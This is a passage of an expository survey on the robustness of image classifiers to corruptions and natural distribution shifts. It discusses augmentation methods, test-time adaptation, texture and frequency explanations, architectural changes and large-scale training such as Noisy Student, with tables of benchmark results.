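On ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes, ResNet-50's error is 7.9%. Augmentation narrowed the gap in error between photographs and renditions from 56 points to 45, more than the larger network did. It probably helped because networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture, and a toy burger or an embroidered one doesn't have the texture of a real burger. Alterations that disrupt texture make it less useful during training, and training on stylized pictures helped in the same way.

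The blurry photographs were 1,000 pictures that Hendrycks et al. found by adding the word "blurry" to their searches. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, which Hendrycks et al. took as a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests. However, augmentation lowered the error on real blur by only 7 points, compared with 20 points (from 65% to 45%) on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs. Some of the real photographs may be hard for reasons other than blur, which would hide part of the benefit.

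In the shop test, a network sorted pictures from Google Street View into 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies. It was trained on 200,000 pictures taken by a new camera system in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Its error rose from 27.2% by less than 2 points on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year, but roughly doubled on pictures from France. AugMix barely reduced the error on the French pictures, and DeepAugment raised it slightly, to 59.1%. French shopfronts have a different design, which warping or recolouring pictures of American ones doesn't reproduce.

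Hendrycks et al. found a similar limit with photographs of clothes. When the clothes appeared at another size, from another angle or partly hidden, a standard network's score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 out of 100. The best method scored only 58.3 on these photographs, and it improved the score on ordinary pictures by about as much. Augmentation therefore helped most where the shift changed texture or fine detail, and larger models showed much the same pattern.

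### Do augmentations only help with similar corruptions?

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argued that leaving the test corruptions out of training was too weak a safeguard. AugMix, for example, doesn't use motion blur, but it can overlay several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like motion blur. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained with geometric changes such as shifts did much better on motion blur than a standard network, while networks trained with colour changes did not.

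To measure this resemblance, they ran pictures through an ordinary classifier and recorded the values f̂ in its last hidden layer. The effect of an alteration t is the average change it makes to those values:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Next, they drew 100,000 alterations from an augmentation method and found the one closest to a corruption's average effect. The minimal sample distance is

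MSD = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where a runs over the sampled alterations and the average covers random examples c of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used the closest alteration because a network needs to see only a few similar pictures. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

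They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If the gains come from training images resembling the test images, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To build a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and a single-frequency wave pattern. They chose the ten before looking at the augmentation methods' results, and set the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C.

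| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

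Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but lost nearly all of its advantage on the new corruptions. The broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Models whose robustness came mainly from their design or from extra data showed no consistent drop. A small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, had a lower error on the new corruptions (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%), so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

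The averages combine very different results on individual corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 31 points on the single-frequency pattern but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles. If just two of the ten corruptions had been left out of the average, Patch Gaussian would have scored no better than standard training. Ten or 15 corruptions are a small sample of the ways a picture can be altered, so Mintun and colleagues recommended keeping some dissimilar corruptions aside for a final test.

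The researchers were still optimistic about augmentation, because training on a simple alteration helped with many more complicated corruptions that resembled it, and adding unrelated alterations did little harm. A developer could therefore keep widening the range of alterations used in training.

PRIME was an attempt to widen it, and Modas and colleagues tested it on the new corruptions. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar was 40.0% with standard training, 46.5% with AugMix, 48.3% with DeepAugment and 49.6% with PRIME. PRIME scored highest, but its gain over standard training was only about 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C, and the other two methods kept at least as large a share of their gains. Modas and colleagues found that PRIME's training pictures were less than half as far from the ImageNet-C corruptions as AugMix's, and suggested that this might explain PRIME's better scores. That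 supports the mechanism Mintun and colleagues proposed.

Training on alterations that resemble the benchmark's can still be useful, since real photos may well contain similar noise and blur. But the 9.4 points that DeepAugment and AugMix gained on the new set are a better guide to robustness against unforeseen corruptions than the 17.1 they gained on the old one. The degree of resemblance may also explain why Taori and colleagues saw little benefit on natural shifts while Hendrycks and colleagues saw a clear one on some. Mintun and colleagues suggested that gains carry over when the real change looks like the synthetic one, though they didn't test this on real pictures.

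### Adapting to the test pictures

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) left the training unchanged and used the corrupted pictures to adjust the trained network, an approach called test-time adaptation.

Their method relies on batch normalization, a step that ResNet-50 and most other convolutional networks of the time used between layers. It takes the output of each filter, subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range:

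normalized value = (value − μ) / σ

A trained network normally keeps using the μ and σ computed from its clean training pictures. Suppose fog weakens a filter's response in every picture. The stored mean μ is then too high, and the later layers receive values that were rare in training, even if the filter still responds more strongly to burgers than to teapots. Schneider and colleagues recalculated μ and σ from the corrupted pictures, which requires no labels or further training.

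With only a few pictures, the new estimates are unreliable, so they mixed them with the old ones:

μ = (N × μ(training) + n × μ(new)) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N sets how much weight the old mean keeps. With N = 16 and n = 8, the new pictures get a third of the weight. The same formula applies to the variance σ².

Adapting to a single picture lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Adapting to eight lowered it to 65.0, and adapting to a large number lowered it to 62.2. The method improved all 25 networks in a standard software library, typically by about 10 points. It also added to the gains from augmentation, lowering the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported similar benefits at about the same time.

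These results suggest that much of the information a network needs to recognize a picture survives corruption, but that poorly scaled values keep the network from using it. The adapted scores are not directly comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C scores, for which a network must classify each picture without access to others with the same corruption.

Such pictures are available when a disturbance lasts. A hospital scanner gives all its images the same character, dirt on a factory camera affects every picture it takes, and a car's camera may record hail for minutes during a storm. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation barely changed the error, which was 61.1% without it and 60.9% with it. Adaptation didn't help on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A either, though it lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%. It made almost no difference to a large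 network first trained on Instagram pictures, whose mCE was 51.7 before adaptation and 51.6 after.

Later methods also adjust some of the network's weights while it is in use. A common one, Tent, changes the scale and shift that follow each normalization to make the network's predictions on the new pictures more confident. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared Tent with plain recalculation on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Recalculation raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average and Tent by 13.3, too small a difference to establish which was better. At the highest severity, recalculation raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. The average gain was 26 points on noise but less than 5 on weather. Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly mild ones such as slight changes of brightness, where the network was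 already at least 90% accurate.

On ImageNet-C the newer methods have a clearer advantage, but they take longer. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on the most severe corruptions. A standard ResNet-50 got 18.2% of the pictures right. Recalculating the statistics raised this to 31.7% and took only about 3% more time than the paper's limit for ordinary processing. The best weight-adjusting method reached 49.1% but took four times as long.

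When pictures arrived as fast as the unadapted network could process them, and any batch a method missed counted as wrong, recalculation scored 30.8% and the best weight-adjusting method 18.7%. No method was best under all conditions, and recalculation reduced accuracy on defocus blur from 17.9% to 15.1%. A developer would need to know how quickly pictures arrive and what is likely to be wrong with them before choosing a method.

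Recent work also tests harder cases than many pictures with the same corruption. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes tests with single pictures, mixtures of corruptions and uneven numbers of pictures per class. Its models use other kinds of normalization, including the one common in vision transformers, which calculates its statistics separately for each picture. These models have no stored averages to replace, so adaptation has to change something else. NEO, a 2025 method, adjusts a network's internal features without retraining any weights. Sreeram and colleagues found that it came first more often than any other method on a vision transformer when time was limited, but never when there was no time limit.

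## Why some corruptions stay hard for standard architectures

An average such as the mCE hides large differences between corruptions. A standard ResNet-50 scores worst on frosted-glass blur (a corruption error of 89), elastic distortion (85) and impulse noise (83), and best on fog (66) and brightness (57). But these scores are relative to AlexNet's error rates, so a high one can mean either that the corruption is difficult or that AlexNet handled it fairly well. The table therefore also gives the share of pictures ResNet-50 gets wrong, calculated as before from the AlexNet error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published.

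| Corruption | ResNet-50's corruption error | Pictures it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 82.6 | 76.2% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 88.6 | 73.2% |
| Shot noise | 81.6 | 73.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 70.7% |
| Snow | 77.8 | 67.5% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 63.8% |
| Frost | 74.8 | 61.9% |
| Motion blur | 78.0 | 61.3% |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 61.3% |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 60.9% |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 55.2% |
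| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 54.8% |
| Fog | 66.1 | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 46.6% |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 32.0% |

Elastic distortion drops from second place to twelfth, level with fog. Its score is high because progress on it was slow. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error fell by only 10 points on elastic distortion, compared with 28 on fog. Frosted-glass blur and impulse noise rank near the top on both measures, so they are the clearest examples of corruptions that stayed hard.

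Researchers have proposed several causes: reliance on texture, sensitivity to particular spatial frequencies, the way networks shrink an image as they process it, and filters that cover only a small part of the image at a time.

### Texture and shape

Noise and blur easily destroy an object's texture but usually leave its outline recognizable. A network that identifies objects mainly by texture should therefore lose more accuracy than a person does. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely on texture by using pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures with a style-transfer program and had people and networks sort them into 16 categories.

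Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet and 22% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50, the newer and more accurate of the two networks, therefore relied more on texture than AlexNet did.

The researchers then gave every ImageNet training picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for telling classes apart. After training on these pictures, a ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time.

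They also tested BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they trained and tested it on stylized pictures, that fell to 10%, compared with 79% for a full ResNet-50. A network can therefore do well on ordinary ImageNet by recognizing small patches and seldom needs to recognize a whole shape, although ResNet-50 can learn to do so.

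Training on ordinary and stylized pictures together lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Error rates fell by 12 to 13 points on the three kinds of noise and 11 on pixelation, but by less than 6 on frosted-glass blur and about 1 on fog. They rose slightly on zoom blur and brightness. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the network further on ordinary pictures alone, the mCE rose to 73.8, erasing more than half of the improvement.

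Stylized training encourages a network to use shape and also shows it a great variety of surfaces. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated these two effects by training on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. They keep the outlines but contain no texture or variety of style. In experiments with 20 ImageNet classes and a smaller ResNet, the network gave shape-based answers on 63 of 400 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted after ordinary training, 144 after stylized training and 155 after training on edge maps.

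The network trained on edge maps relied on shape at least as much as the one trained on stylized pictures, but it was not consistently better on corrupted pictures. The most robust network was trained on stylized edges overlaid with the original photograph. This mixture brought texture back and made the network rely on shape much less. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the preference for shape was a by-product. If so, stylized training is another form of strong data augmentation, like AugMix or PRIME. Consistent with this, two training methods later tested in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) were meant to encourage the use of shape but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.3 and 0.8 points.

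The cat-and-elephant test may also exaggerate how much networks depend on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the style-transfer program spread the new texture over the background as well as the object, which made the texture cue stronger. Human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

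Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that the network relies mostly on local shape.

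However, these percentages are not a fair comparison of texture and shape, because by the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture may therefore matter more than the 80% suggests. But dependence on small-scale shape would help explain the poor scores on frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion, which both disturb small outlines and leave the overall layout intact.

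Different training can change what ResNet-50 relies on. It kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle when trained with a modern recipe that used stronger augmentation and a longer schedule. ConvNeXtV2, a much newer convolutional design, kept only slightly more, at 65%.

### Spatial frequency

Unlike texture, spatial frequency has an exact definition. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry grain, fur and sharp edges. Most of the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies.

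Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, worked out which frequencies each corruption changes. If C(X) is the corrupted version of picture X, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, then

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Gaussian noise has a high share of high-frequency energy because it affects all frequencies equally. Fog has a low share because it adds a smooth haze. Loss of contrast also has a low share because it weakens every frequency in proportion to its strength, and the strongest frequencies in a photograph are the low ones.

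To find out which frequencies disturb a network, they added one wave pattern at a time:

X̃ = X + r × v × U

Here U is a wave of a single frequency, v is its strength, and r is either 1 or −1. Standard networks were sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise were far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

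The table shows how this affects the accuracy of five ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Two used a filter that removed either the high frequencies or the very lowest ones from each picture. Yin and colleagues removed the changes to brightness and contrast from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations.

| Pictures | Standard | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | Lowest frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
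|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

(These accuracies are higher than the error rates given earlier would imply, partly because the published ImageNet-C pictures also have light JPEG compression, which this experiment left out.)

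Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 25 points but lowered it by about 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. Noise spoils fine detail, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore detail and rely more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast change. Filters that removed high frequencies produced the same pattern of gains and losses without any noise in training, and filters that removed the lowest frequencies reversed it. Both results support this explanation.

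For images with frosted-glass blur, removing fine detail raised accuracy from 42% to 60%. The standard network must have been relying on detail that the blur had made misleading.

Frequency does not fully explain which corruptions stay hard. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold so much of the information in photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and low contrast as harder to achieve, since random changes to low frequencies destroy the normal structure of a photograph.

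Training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on foggy ones, because the training was narrow. AutoAugment's more varied training improved accuracy on both. In the ImageNet experiment, it improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 corruptions and reduced it only on zoom blur, by less than 3 points.

### Downsampling

A network like ResNet-50 shrinks a picture as it processes it. Its first layer applies its filters to a 224 × 224 pixel picture only at every second position in each direction. Later layers repeat this until a 7 × 7 grid remains.

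The sparse sampling in standard architectures can cause aliasing. If a network samples a pattern of fine stripes at too few points, the stripes look like a broad band that isn't in the picture. High-frequency noise can turn into false coarse structure in the same way. Shifting the picture slightly also changes which points the network samples, which can change its prediction.

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this instability with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences of nearly identical pictures. In one type of sequence, a photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame, a change a person would hardly notice. AlexNet's answer changed from one frame to the next 11.0% of the time. ResNet-50's answer changed 44% as often, or about 4.8% of the time.

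The standard remedy is to blur the signal slightly before sampling it. In *PushPull-Net*, Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) used the same recipe to train ResNet-50s with and without blur filters. The more effective of two designs reduced errors by 30% on pixelated images, 13% on JPEG-compressed images and about 10% on noisy images. For every type of blur and weather, the reduction was 4% or less.

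Downsampling is therefore a weakness of the architecture, but mainly for corruptions that add false fine detail, such as the hard edges of pixelation. It explains little of why fog and frosted-glass blur are hard.

### Filters modelled on the visual cortex

Some researchers have tried to improve the first layer of a network by copying the early stages of human and animal vision. The push-pull filter of Bennabhaktula and colleagues imitates cells that respond to one pattern and are inhibited by its opposite. An ordinary "push" filter w might respond to a light area next to a dark one. The matching "pull" filter responds to the reverse:

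w(pull) = w(max) + w(min) − w

where w(max) and w(min) are the largest and smallest values in w. The layer subtracts one response from the other:

output = r(x ∗ w) − α × r(x ∗ w(pull) ∗ 1) + b

Here x is the image, ∗ means applying a filter, and r replaces negative values with zero. 1 is a filter that averages over neighbouring positions, α sets the strength of the inhibition, and b is a constant. At a real edge, the push response is strong and the pull response is weak, so the output stays high. In an area with only random noise, the two responses are about equal and largely cancel.

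In ResNet-50, a push-pull first layer reduced average error on ImageNet-C by about 3%. Most of this came from pixelation, where errors fell by 19%, and elastic distortion, where they fell by 9%. Errors on noise fell by only 1 or 2%, and errors on fog rose by 2%. On CIFAR-10-C, the layer helped with high-frequency corruptions but gave no consistent benefit on low-frequency ones. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* also tested push-pull filters on CIFAR-10-C and found a larger gain on Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45% to 63%. But average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose only from 68.3% to 70.3%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2 points.

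*PushPull-Net* reports a record mCE of 49.95 for ResNet-50 with both push-pull filters and PRIME. That figure is a plain average error, without the usual division by AlexNet's errors. On the usual scale it would be about 63, which is worse than the 57.5 that Modas and colleagues reached with PRIME alone. *PushPull-Net*'s short training schedule probably explains much of the difference.

VOneNet copies biology more literally. It puts a model of V1, the primary visual cortex, in front of an ordinary network, and training adjusts only the network behind it. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as containing Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. The filters' properties come from measurements of real neurons. The front end also imitates two types of V1 cell and adds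 random variation like that of nerve signals.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy on ImageNet-C as 40.3% for VOneNet and 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50. Another design with Gabor filters, which detect stripes, scored only 37.5%, so these filters alone are not enough to improve robustness. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the filters have to reproduce the responses of real neurons.

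Gabor front ends also have the frequency trade-off. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the high-frequency filters makes a network more robust to blur but less robust to adversarial attacks.

Yang and colleagues made a ResNet-50 more robust by changing how its early layers were trained, without adding new filters. They found that these layers' responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures were most alike early in training, then drifted apart. So they stopped updating the early layers soon after training began and kept training the later ones. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Restoring the early layers to a saved earlier state partway through training, then updating them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%. Both gains are about three times as large as VOneNet's.

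The researchers attribute this to robust features that the early layers learn and then lose. But freezing may help simply because it stops these layers from adapting too closely to the fine detail of clean photographs. In the researchers' own experiments with 100 classes, freezing worked slightly better the earlier it happened, right back to the start of training, when the layers had learned almost nothing. Under either explanation, a standard ResNet-50 loses robustness through what it learns in ordinary training.

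### Attention and the whole picture

A filter in a convolutional network covers a few pixels, and the network combines information from distant parts of a picture only after many layers. If noise corrupts one part of a picture of a cheeseburger, the early layers can't use the rest of the burger to interpret that part.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found some support for this explanation in networks that process a picture at several scales at once. Two such designs had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50, although they made slightly more errors on clean pictures. One of them was noticeably better on noise.

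Vision transformers go further, because attention combines information from all the patches of a picture in a single layer:

output for patch i = sum over all patches j of a(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information from patch j. The weights a(i, j) add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each picture. A convolutional filter instead uses the same weights for every picture and sums only over neighbouring positions.

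In large comparisons, transformers are often more robust than convolutional networks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) measures 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel in a picture, by their worst result across the 15 standard corruptions. The transformer models did much better than the convolutional ones. But the models also differed in age, size and training, so attention is not the only possible explanation for the gap. The paper also counts InternImage, the most robust model, as a transformer, although it is built from convolutions.

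*Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (Riaz and Smeaton, 2025) tested models on images in which grids covered parts of objects. BEiT, a vision transformer, beat convolutional networks and other transformers by margins of up to 37%. BEiT was pretrained on images with patches hidden, which is similar to covering them with grids. Its lead over other transformers suggests that this pretraining mattered at least as much as attention.

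Yang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison, testing several architectures on 100 ImageNet classes. WideResNet-50, a purely convolutional network, and MobileViT-S, which combines convolutions with attention, were almost equally accurate on clean images. The other columns give corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Test | WideResNet-50 | MobileViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 85.6% | 85.4% |
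| ImageNet-C corruptions | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet-C-bar, with less familiar corruptions | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Corruptions that take account of depth in the scene | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| ImageNetV2 pictures with corruptions | 92.1 | 92.9 |

Attention brought no advantage on any of these tests. The most robust of the five architectures, MambaOut-femto, uses no attention, although it was also the most accurate on clean pictures. This is only modest evidence against transformers, since MobileViT-S is a small hybrid and WideResNet-50 is many times larger. A better test would compare a pure transformer with a convolutional network of the same size, trained on the same pictures with the same recipe.

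Training recipes can create or hide a difference between architectures. The early-layer methods of Yang and colleagues lowered WideResNet-50's corruption error from 88.3 to about 72, but MobileViT-S's only from 88.8 to 87.0. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), changing only the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments, made a small vision transformer more robust to every family of corruptions. Another training method, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.4 to 2.5 points across a range of architectures.

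A developer who replaces an old ResNet-50 with a modern transformer will probably see fewer errors on corrupted images, but much of the improvement may come from the newer training recipe. In the shuffling test of Burgert and colleagues, the recipe accounted for most of the difference between an old ResNet-50 and a modern network. But several other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and ConvMixer, still depended heavily on local shape despite modern training.

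### Lost information, limited architecture or undemanding training

A classifier can fail on a corrupted picture because the picture no longer holds enough information, because the architecture can't extract the information, or because training never required the network to use it. Changing the training can fix only the last of these problems.

If a person or a model can still recognize a corrupted picture, the information needed to recognize it hasn't been lost. People recognize many noisy and blurred photographs that defeat a standard network. Retraining a network can also show that the information is there. Yin and colleagues held out one corruption, trained CIFAR-10 networks on nearly all of the others, and then tested them on the one held out. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on frosted-glass blur, from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 82% to 90% on contrast. These gains show that the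 pictures still held most of the information, but not that the networks were robust to unfamiliar damage, because the training corruptions included other kinds of blur and noise. Li and colleagues later used fine-tuning to show that even much stranger distortions leave a usable signal.

The retrained networks averaged 95% on clean pictures, 10 points more than on frosted-glass blur. Some of that gap may come from information the blur destroyed, and some may be recoverable with better training, but the experiment can't separate the two. If retraining had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret for the same reason. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, where people may not recognize some pictures either, lost information probably accounts for a larger share of the errors.

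To detect a limit of the architecture, researchers have to keep the training the same and change the design. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 10% on stylized pictures even after training on them, which is a clear case of such a limit. ResNet-50 has a milder one, since blur filters help it recognize pixelated pictures.

The evidence that undemanding training is a cause comes from experiments that keep the architecture and change the training, such as those with stylized pictures, noise and frozen early layers. In a particularly direct test, Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, left its filters unchanged and used corrupted pictures to retune only the scale and shift that follow each normalization step. The network became considerably more robust to the corruptions. Its filters must already have detected useful features in the corrupted pictures,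 but ordinary training had given those features little weight. The gains that Schneider and colleagues got from recalculating normalization statistics fit the same explanation.

Bennabhaktula and colleagues used one recipe and one base network throughout their experiments, so their results allow a rough comparison between changing the architecture and changing the training pictures. The standard ResNet-50 got 66.7% of the corrupted pictures wrong. Push-pull filters lowered this to 64.5% and blur filters to 62.6%, while training with PRIME's altered pictures lowered it to 52.2%. Adding push-pull filters to PRIME lowered it further, to 50.0%. For this network, changing the training pictures reduced the error rate more than three times as much as the better of the two architectural changes.

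## 2019 to 2025: larger models and web-scale training data

Data augmentation gets more variety out of the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. From 2019, training on far more photographs brought large gains on corruptions and also on natural shifts, where augmentation had mostly failed.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) supplemented ImageNet with pictures from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million, but ignored JFT's own labels. They trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet and used it to label the extra pictures. They then trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of pictures. The student became the next teacher, and three such rounds produced the best model.

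The student had a harder task than the teacher. The teacher labelled clean pictures, while the student had to give the same labels to altered copies, with random parts of its network switched off. If the teacher called a photograph "cheeseburger", the student had to reach the same answer from a tilted and recoloured version. Its training minimized

loss = average of ℓ(y, f(x′)) over labelled pictures + average of ℓ(ŷ, f(u′)) over unlabelled pictures

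Here x′ and u′ are altered copies, f is the student with parts switched off, y is the true label and ŷ is the teacher's label. The function ℓ measures how far the student's prediction is from the label.

The student saw 81 million of the 300 million new pictures. Xie and colleagues kept only those that a small network could label with some confidence, and at most 130,000 per class.

The table compares the result with that of the same network, EfficientNet-L2, trained without the extra pictures, and with the previous record, set by a model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The two mCE columns are for pictures 224 and 299 pixels wide.

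| Network | mCE at 224 | mCE at 299 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pictures | 45.7 | – | 61.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 49.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 30.0 | 28.3 | 83.7% |

Noisy Student lowered the best mCE from 45.7 to 30.0 at the same image size. The usually cited score of 28.3 was measured at a different image size and comes from a later revision of the paper. The first version, from November 2019, reported 31.2.

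Comparing the same network with and without Noisy Student training is more informative. At 299 pixels, the training raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on corrupted pictures by 11 points, from 66.6% to 77.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 3 points. The resulting model was roughly 11 points less accurate on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones. For ResNet-50, the gap had been 37 points, or 16 with the best combination of augmentations.

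### ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

The gain on ImageNet-A, which looks even more impressive, depends on how Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose the pictures in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They picked 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing any two would be a bad mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Then they downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post pictures of wildlife.

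The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then capped how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and 80 went into the test. The full test set has 7,500 pictures.

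Many of the images left after filtering show that networks rely on the background. They associate snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive frames of one video, a swimming alligator was labeled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. People classify about 90% of the images correctly, by the researchers' estimate, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%.

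Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues found that ten times more labelled training pictures raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and they considered better architectures more promising. The Noisy Student results partly support this view, since EfficientNet-L2 scored 49.6% without extra pictures, compared with 6.1% for ResNet-152. But the extra pictures and noisy training added another 34 points, far more than one would expect from the earlier experiment.

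ObjectNet is a natural shift that was not filtered against one model in this way. Crowd workers photographed everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might be lying on its side in a cluttered room. Because of the clutter, it can be unclear which object in a picture the label refers to, as Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

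Djolonga and colleagues also measured the effects of more data and a larger model separately. They trained a large ResNet on between 1 million and 13 million pictures from ImageNet-21K, then continued its training on ImageNet. Compared with a short run on 1 million pictures, a run ten times as long on 13 million cut the error on shifted pictures by 20 to 30%. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger network cut it by 5 to 20%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself improved only marginally, so they concluded that scale disproportionately helps accuracy under shift.

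Some of this disproportion may just reflect how scores on the tests were already related. For example, each extra point on ImageNet had long come with eight or more points on ImageNet-A. Across 39 models, Djolonga and colleagues also found that most robustness scores added little information about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy. Testing at a higher resolution alone raised many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so results from papers that use different image sizes can differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

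### CLIP
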